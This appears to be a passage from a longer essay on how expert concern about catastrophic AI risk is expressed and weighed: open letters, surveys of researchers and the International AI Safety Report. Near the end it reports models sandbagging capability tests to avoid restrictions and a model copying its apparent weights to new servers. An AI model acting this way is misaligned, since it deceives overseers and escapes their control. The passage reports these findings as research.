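The same thing happened in July 2026, when AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI. The signers wanted the option to buy time and did not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Yet ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies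 are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that top staff had urged the government to slow the pace. Organisers who want a slowdown may not mind such headlines, but cautious signers can later say, correctly, that they never agreed to a slowdown.

As a partial solution, the July organisers let signers attach comments in a personal capacity, so that the shared text could stay modest while individuals committed themselves to more. Seventy-six signers did so. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the text would help establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. He also wanted the companies to start designing them without waiting for the government.

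*The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 attracted a broad range of signers in a different way. It is precise about its target, but Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, noted that its signers rarely agree on anything about AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed it, as did the head of PauseAI, which wants to stop building it. Torres, the critic of the movement around MIRI, and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also signed.

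The November statement makes clear that its signers oppose Anthropic but is quite vague about why. It accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that makes it easier for people with different plans to oppose the company together. An accelerationist can take it to mean that Anthropic wants too many rules, while CAIS's own complaint is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

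### What each kind of name adds

The 2015 letter relied mainly on AI researchers, whose signatures countered the objection that only outsiders worried about the subject. The 2023 statement added signatories who had worked on the dangers it compared AI risk to. Allison Macfarlane had chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Andy Weber had been responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence at the Pentagon. They could vouch for how seriously governments treat such threats, but not for how likely AI is to become one.

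Company heads know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, and they appear to speak against their own interests. Ordinary employees have some of the same knowledge and less control over their company's public relations. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the July list made on its first day, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Meta's leaders had stayed away in 2023, but its chief scientist signed this time. Jacob Coxon also signed, and his resignation from Anthropic six weeks later drew much more attention.

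Some of the apparent spread from universities to companies is due to people changing jobs. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed as Berkeley professors in 2023 and as vice-presidents in 2026, Song at Meta and Dragan at Google. By 2026 they had inside knowledge, but they no longer had the independence that made a professor's name useful.

The July numbers also look smaller against the size of the companies. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count of 546 signers among Anthropic's 5,567 employees, or 9.8 per cent. By 2 August the total had risen to 1,324, according to Willison. A list of volunteers can establish that at least that many people hold a view, but it is very little evidence of what everyone else thinks. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy, or, in sales for example, thought that a letter on AI research was outside their job.

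*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of unions and religious groups, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. Its supporters also include both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. None of these organisations has special knowledge of whether an AI could escape control, and many probably worry more about jobs or children. But they have members who vote, so politicians may find them harder to ignore than computer scientists. Their support makes the concern politically mainstream, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

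The relevance of fame in another subject is harder to assess. The signers of the November statement include three Fields medallists, as well as the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the economist Oliver Hart. These five are no better able than other educated people to predict what AI will do. But much of the statement is about the gap between a company's words and its conduct, which a law professor or an economist can judge well.

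The people who lent their authority to company leaders can also withdraw it. At least 16 people signed both CAIS's 2023 statement, which Amodei and three other Anthropic co-founders also signed, and CAIS's 2026 attack on Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards. Notebookcheck names Guidelight as one of the two organisers of the July statement that Amodei signed. By November Adler was telling Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

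### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics regard these signatures as safety-washing, a way for company leaders to advertise their products and themselves. In *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing ‘risk of extinction’*, Bicheno (2023) thought the companies' growing concern looked increasingly disingenuous while they were speeding up.

The other part of the charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Altman supported government licences for the most advanced models in the same month that he signed the 2023 statement. OpenAI could afford a licence that costs millions, but the expense might put a small competitor out of business. That month Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law, though he soon withdrew the remark. Andrew Ng, still a sceptic, argued in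 October 2023 that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

Amodei's proposals of July 2026 are open to similar suspicion. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) that help Chinese developers. Those developers give away models that compete with Anthropic's paid ones. He did not ask for an outright ban on these free models, and someone who feared misuse would want some of the same controls.

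Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Most academic signers had no AI product to sell either. Several executives held the belief before they had companies to promote. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems* five years before Anthropic existed. The executives therefore probably did not invent the fear for commercial gain, though they may have learned to use it for that purpose later.

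Defenders also offer an explanation for why people who fear a technology would race to build it. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both slow down, but each expects that slowing alone would lose its lead without making the world any safer. Both will then race, however sincere they are. The July signers described their position in these terms, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this situation in its title. Anthropic has a more optimistic version. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and a careful developer shows that it can succeed commercially.

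This defence means that racing doesn't by itself prove a company insincere. That is a weakness as well as a strength, because a cynical company would behave the same way. CAIS's complaint that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause has the same problem. A company would drop them if it had concluded that pausing alone was useless, but also if it had never meant to honour them.

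Public warnings are also poor evidence when an organization gives up little by making them. Anthropic's share prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google joined Nvidia's letter in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic was the only frontier company to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI then endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within days. The two positions are hard to combine in practice because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but OpenAI could sign both without choosing between them.

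Better evidence would come from situations in which sincere and strategic signers would behave differently:

- **Private records.** Emails and board minutes from before a statement would show whether its signers worried about the danger when they had no audience.
- **Lobbying on particular bills.** A sincere signer should sometimes support rules that hurt their own company more than its competitors. Someone who wants an advantage will favour regulation in general and fight the clauses that bind.
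- **Consistency between audiences.** The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) collects what company leaders have said about extreme risks, including Amodei's warning to Congress about biological weapons. Researchers could compare such records with what the same leaders told investors in the same month.
- **Promises that become expensive.** Tegmark pointed out, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that companies which once broadly prohibited military work now seek it. A company that kept a costly promise while its rivals abandoned theirs would be much more believable.

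On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. They gained no personal publicity, so self-promotion is a poor explanation for their signatures, although some may have wanted to help their employer look responsible. But anonymous signers could not lend the statement their reputations, and the organisers put Schulman and the chief scientists at the top of the list.

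The strongest test would come if governments built the tools the July signers asked for. A company could no longer use the excuse that nobody can stop alone, because its competitors would have to slow down too. If its leaders still refused inspections or argued for a limit just high enough to allow their next model, their signatures would look strategic.

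## What surveys of experts measure and what they do not

A survey can show more than an open letter about what experts as a group believe, because its organisers choose whom to ask. The most quoted result, from the Berkeley research organisation AI Impacts, is a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led four of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, which in 2022 were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 738 participants in 2022 (17 per cent of those contacted) and 2,778 in October 2023 (15 per cent). The questions hardly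 changed between rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are reasonably comparable over time.

All participants in the 2023 survey considered a future with "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each participant also received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species.

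| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

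These probabilities all cover more than extinction. A respondent who expects people to survive forever under machine rule should count that outcome too.

The median is the middle answer, and it can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. Their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.2 per cent, the same as the real figures for the first question in the table. Two of the ten see no danger, and one thinks disaster is likely. Saying that this group "thinks there is a 5 per cent chance" would be misleading, since only two of them gave that answer.

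Medians can also exaggerate the effect of wording. The median for the question about control is twice as high as for the first question, but the share of people answering at least 10 per cent differs by only four percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once that share passes half. Even so, the question about control should not have the higher median, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap this small could be chance, but the results don't suggest that respondents were carefully adding up scenarios.

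The wording of the question matters much more for dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace's team does not know why the answers are 69 years apart.

Surprisingly, the median probability experts gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Over the same 14 months, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Support for giving AI safety research more priority had already risen from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022, and was 70 per cent in 2023.

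Up to 2023, the concern became respectable without the typical researcher's estimate of the danger going up. In 2016, when Krueger felt that strangers at conferences were humouring him, the median respondent already put the chance of something like extinction at 5 per cent. This fits the Center for AI Safety's theory that many researchers had a concern they did not know their colleagues shared. It fits less well with the idea that improvements in AI convinced researchers of the danger, though the improvements did convince them that the technology was coming sooner. The field also grew very quickly, so most of the people who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2016. A separate 2019 survey of conference authors, which Grace's team summarises, found a median of only 2 per cent.

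The results of the 2024 round have been slow to appear. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for newer figures, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. Researchers were still citing the 2023 survey in mid-2026, although it predates most of the recent progress in AI.

### The 85 per cent who did not answer

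About 85 per cent of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. Suppose that 40 per cent of those who did put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 10 per cent or more. They would make up about 6 per cent of everyone contacted. The true share who hold that view could then be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the non-respondents share it, to 91 per cent, if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about who responds.

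Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, offered an example in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be about 20 per cent instead of 40. To see why, take 100 respondents, of whom 40 are worried and 60 are not. Dividing the 40 by three, to undo their greater eagerness, leaves about 13 worried people for every 60 others, which is 18 per cent. Other assumptions give other results:

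| How likely worried researchers were to answer, compared with the rest | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |
| Five times as likely | 12% |

The share of worried researchers in the field could be as low as 6 per cent only if all of them answered the survey and about one in ten of the others did.

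The 5 per cent median is more sensitive to who chose to answer. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If these people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as colleagues who gave it a lower chance, they would make up only half of everyone invited. With any larger gap, the median among everyone invited would be below 5 per cent.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such bias is probably small. She gives several kinds of evidence:

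- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end. If questions about extinction annoyed people, more of them should have left on meeting one.
- Only 10.3 per cent said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.
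- Among respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little, the median was also 5 per cent.

The last point is the strongest. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote their view of it, so it is very unlikely that committed believers produced the headline figure. But smaller differences in who responds can have ordinary causes. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They were only a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate has little effect on the results, but it shows that response rates could plausibly differ between groups by a factor of about 1.4. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of disaster, so the biases don't all run in one direction.

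It is therefore safer to say that a substantial minority of AI researchers put the risk at at least 10 per cent than to say that the typical researcher puts it at 5 per cent. Even with Christiano's threefold difference, nearly one in five put the risk that high.

### Objections to the questions

Some researchers objected to the survey when newspapers reported the 2023 results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and focused on how much to worry rather than on careful analysis of the risks. He also disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts.

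Dietterich illustrates the problem with non-response, since his views kept him out of the sample. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts that the figure is so high. If it is, and if all of these people put the risk below 10 per cent and the other non-respondents resemble those who answered, the 40 per cent in the example would fall to about 37 per cent.

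Dietterich's complaint about the assumption that such machines will exist applies to the question about long-run outcomes, but the three questions about extinction do not include that assumption. If respondents doubted that such machines would ever exist, they should have given lower answers to those three questions, but they did not. Either they had few doubts or they did not account for them, and the second possibility supports Dietterich's view that most respondents weren't doing careful risk analysis.

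Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that Grace's team had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Roytburg and Miller found that ethics and safety researchers mostly co-author papers within their own field, so a sample without the ethics conferences excludes many of the people most likely to object to the questions. Mitchell also suspected that junior people were more likely to answer, but Grace's team found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome.

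Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are two of the main donors to AI safety. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the survey's funding went to paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each, to reduce bias. Her reply addresses deliberate slanting better than the choice of subject, because a funder that doesn't influence the answers can still decide which questions researchers can afford to ask.

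Small percentages are also hard to interpret. Grace's team cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than people who answered in another format. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed by the format, but some of them may still use "5 per cent" to mean only that they think the outcome is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

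Grace thinks the figures disprove the common assertion that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey does not have to be very precise for that purpose, and she does not claim that the figures are reliable forecasts.

### What researchers worry about without prompting

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted thousands of answers by hand after trying automated methods (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3 per cent put existential risk first (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent of participants saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits.

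This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because the same person can give both answers. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about false information, which she already sees every day. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, too, 86 per cent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. Asking for a probability makes people consider an event they might not have brought up themselves, and asking only for their greatest worry leaves out their other worries.

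The London survey also has a problem with non-response. AI Impacts, admittedly a rival, puts the survey's response rate at 4 per cent and says that the team discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. If only 4 per cent answered, the share of all those invited who would put existential risk first could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 per cent. The survey is good evidence that extinction isn't the first thing most researchers think of, but much weaker evidence that they consider it negligible.

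### Other experts and other catastrophes

The figures vary even more across other groups, partly because the groups mean different things by a catastrophe.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, debated the main threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Neither group is obviously more credible. The experts know the technology better, but people who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to specialise in its risks. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, and that experience may not help much in forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

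In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether concern goes with knowledge of the safety literature. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Of those, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas.

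Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But doubt about the risk may cause people's unfamiliarity with those concepts rather than result from it, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of respondents, or roughly ten people, and most of them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field attended. They knew less than other respondents about some standard machine-learning concepts, so both groups had gaps in their knowledge.

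Field's most useful result may be the overlap between two answers. Before reading any arguments, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as an engineer can think that campaigners exaggerate the danger of a dam bursting and still want someone to inspect the dam.

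*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk in up to three rounds. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 12 per cent if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' estimate was at least 10 per cent without further precautions.

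These numbers are much higher than the tournament's, although they cover only five years. The main reason may be the definition of catastrophe. Saeri's team defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (less than 7 per cent of Anthropic's value when it went public), or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and its participants put the chance of AI causing that by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, depending on the group. Quoting "a one in five chance of AI catastrophe" without the definition will mislead most listeners.

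The Delphi panel may also have been unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues say that people who nominate themselves for such a study may be more concerned than other experts. They tracked invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 took part. The other 40 per cent or so of the panel came through a public form or professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them. Participants also rated only the risks they knew well, which are probably the ones that worry them most. Repeated rounds clear up misunderstandings but can't correct for who chose to take part.

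People who work on AI safety are the most worried group. At the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, 59 leading figures in the field gave a median estimate of 25 per cent. Few people would devote a career to preventing something they considered very unlikely, so one would expect a high figure from them whether or not they are right.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy and doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe.

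| Study | Who answered | What counted as a catastrophe | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at AI venues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Specialists and 88 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | Medians of 3% (AI experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) |
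| Field, 2025 | 111 AI researchers and engineers | Left to the respondent | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 experts on AI risks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 leading figures in AI safety | An existential catastrophe | Median 25% |
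| Survey reported by Sandle, 2026 | AI researchers | Not a question about probability | Over half favour slowing or stopping |

The order of the groups is fairly consistent despite the different definitions. Professional forecasters are the least worried, AI researchers come next, and safety specialists are the most worried, so an organiser who wants a particular result can make it much more likely by choosing who counts as an expert.

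### Interviews about automated AI research

Interviews can't measure how common a view is, but they can show why people hold it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about automated AI research, in which AI helps to build its own successors. The team invited 182 researchers and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were at universities.

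Twenty of the 25 named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would speed up every other danger. Seventeen also feared that the technology would move faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could keep improving itself.

The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole profession, because the interviewers found people through papers on self-improving AI, workshops on related subjects, and personal recommendations and contacts at MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers. One PhD student told them that most AI researchers probably didn't think about the problem at all.

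Every interviewee at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that such talk was welcome. One said that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. Academics were more sceptical and more careful about what they said. One said that anyone who raised these ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A company researcher thought that academics feared losing funding.

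The interviewees gave several reasons for the divide. People at the companies had watched AI get better every few months and had seen earlier objections fail. Academics remembered decades of broken promises, and their profession rewards criticism. "If you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough," one professor said. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would separate the two groups even if nobody changed their mind. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate what AI will do, because they need to impress investors.

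Outsiders should give the company researchers' views more weight if the difference comes from seeing unreleased systems, and less if it comes from selection or sales talk. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. With only seven current company researchers and nine academics, they give just a rough picture of the divide, and one of the professors saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. But the interviews do show that where researchers work affects what they can comfortably say, so a survey that draws mainly on universities may miss some concern, and one that draws on companies may partly reflect fashion.

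The academic taboo may already be weakening. ICML accepted a 2026 workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement, much as the big conferences had once accepted safety research.

### Where experts agree

Experts broadly agree that catastrophic AI risk deserves serious attention. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Russell's central worry is that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half of respondents thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. About two-thirds expected good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

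Concern also extends beyond computer science. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports urgent concern about catastrophic AI risks among 111 national security experts. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, supported the survey.

This agreement is quite shallow. Respondents in 2023 did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. 55 per cent said people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers evidently want more work on the danger but think much of the public alarm is confused.

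Experts disagree about the size of the risk. The median estimates of superforecasters and safety specialists differ by a factor of more than 60, and answers within the AI Impacts sample range from zero to near certainty. Experts also disagree about timing, and the forecast date shifts by roughly a human lifetime when the question asks about "occupations" instead of "tasks". The company researchers interviewed in 2025 mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while several academics expected major obstacles.

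Experts also disagree about the remedy. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent a faster one. The majority for slowing or stopping in November 2026 suggests that opinion has shifted considerably since then, but the 2023 question did not offer stopping as an option, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers.

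The 25 interviewees disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies if an AI system crossed them. Some thought a precise limit would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Almost all favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research.

Part of the disagreement over remedies is about how the technology will spread. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, 46 per cent expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, and 54 per cent expected it to reach dozens of states and other groups. An agreement among a handful of companies might work in the first case, but in the second it would leave out most of those who could cause a catastrophe.

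## How official reports and scientific bodies state the risk

A minister who cites a survey or an open letter has to defend its sample or its signers. Governments can avoid some of that trouble by commissioning their own scientific assessment. The main one for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, which grew out of a summit in November 2023.

### From Bletchley to a regular report

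Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. Crooked Timber, an academic blog, describes the summit as a discussion of a possible international body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the governments agreed only to support a report on the state of the science. Britain asked Bengio to lead the report.

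An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Each was ready for the next summit in the series. The process has five stages:

1. Governments set the task, which is to summarise what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can reduce them. They did not ask for policy recommendations, and neither edition makes any.
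2. Bengio leads a team of writers. In 2026 it had 34 members, including him.
3. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
4. A complete draft goes to a panel of experts whom governments and international organisations have nominated, to a group of senior advisers, and to companies and civil society organisations.
5. The writers decide which comments to accept. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result.

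According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the government nominees gave "technical feedback only", so they can object to a sentence but can't remove it. Britain does have a practical role, since staff from its AI Security Institute help run the secretariat and the Crown owns the report's copyright. Bengio wrote that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence, which mattered to him.

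The report's mix of contributors makes it harder to dismiss as the work of one network. Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of claims about imminent superintelligence, helped write both editions. Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey, is a senior adviser, as is Hinton. However, the 2026 writers also include people from Apollo Research and Epoch AI, which belong to the AI safety field. Half of the 24 writers that year had also worked on the first edition.

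The nominating countries have changed less. The first edition lists nominees from 30 countries, and the second lists the same countries except the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The report still went ahead, but it might not have if every government had needed to approve it.

### How the wording on loss of control changed

Both editions have a chapter on loss of control, and comparing them shows which claims the writers were willing to make themselves rather than attribute to others.

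| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | No clear path to regaining control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Systems of the time | Cannot undermine human control; experts agree on this | Show early signs of the relevant abilities, but too weak for loss of control |
| Expert opinion on likelihood | Some say implausible, some say likely, others say modest but worth attention | Some say implausible, others say likely enough to merit attention |
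| Worst outcome | Some experts take human marginalisation or extinction seriously | The same, in the same words |
| What it depends on | AI's abilities and whether it uses them | Abilities, propensity, and where people deploy it |
| Timing | Unlikely within several years unless progress is extremely rapid | Uncertain |

The assessment of existing systems became more worrying. The 2025 report described only "rudimentary" versions of some relevant abilities. The 2026 report described more experiments. Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In another study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But models still could not reliably complete other steps they would need to spread on their own, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks.

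The second edition describes expert opinion slightly more mildly, and it omits the statement that some experts consider loss of control likely, without qualification. This may just be a result of editing, since the chapter also got shorter. Neither edition gives a number for "some experts" in this chapter, so the phrase could mean a handful of researchers or half the profession. The AI Impacts survey has many faults, but it at least gives percentages for the different views.

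The 2026 chapter also relies less on theory than the 2025 chapter. The 2025 chapter describes mathematical models that support the idea of instrumental convergence, because most goals in them would lead a capable AI to escape oversight. Even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off. The chapter also points out a serious weakness, which is that some key models assume, without good reason, that every way an AI could generalise from its training is equally likely. The 2026 chapter leaves these models out and mostly discusses experiments.

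The 2026 chapter also omits the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The 2025 chapter quoted it to show that loss of control worried leading researchers and company heads, so the statement appeared in an official report within 20 months of its publication. That chapter rightly treated it as evidence of concern rather than of the risk itself.

An annual report also dates quickly. The first edition was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note acknowledging its breakthrough on a test he had until recently thought was out of reach. The team published two short updates in late 2025, but the second edition soon dated too. It had found that AI systems did not consistently show the ability to undermine control outside the laboratory. Seven months later, the unsanctioned actions by models at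 Anthropic and OpenAI came to light.

### The comparison with climate science

The IPCC, which the United Nations' environmental and meteorological agencies set up in 1988, gives governments much more control. Scientists write the chapters and answer comments from governments and other experts. Delegates from the 195 member countries then meet the lead authors and must reach consensus on each sentence of the summary for policymakers. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments have more influence over emphasis and omissions than over the findings.

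This procedure makes it awkward for a government to reject the summary later. In 1995 delegates argued at length over how to describe human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong language, and the delegates settled on calling the influence "discernible". The word was weak, but oil exporters had accepted it, and governments could build on it when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol two years later.

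The drawback is that any delegation can hold out against a sentence it finds inconvenient. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the IPCC's work on international cooperation, complained in 2014 that governments had cut almost three-quarters of his team's section of the summary, removing nearly everything that made any one of them uncomfortable. The full chapter kept the material, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

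The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, can include statements that a government would prefer to leave out. For example, the 2025 edition quotes a founding figure of machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. The 195 delegations that approve IPCC summaries would probably not have accepted that line. But no government has adopted the report as its own position, so a minister who dislikes it can say that it gives the views of some scientists. Each edition also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor.

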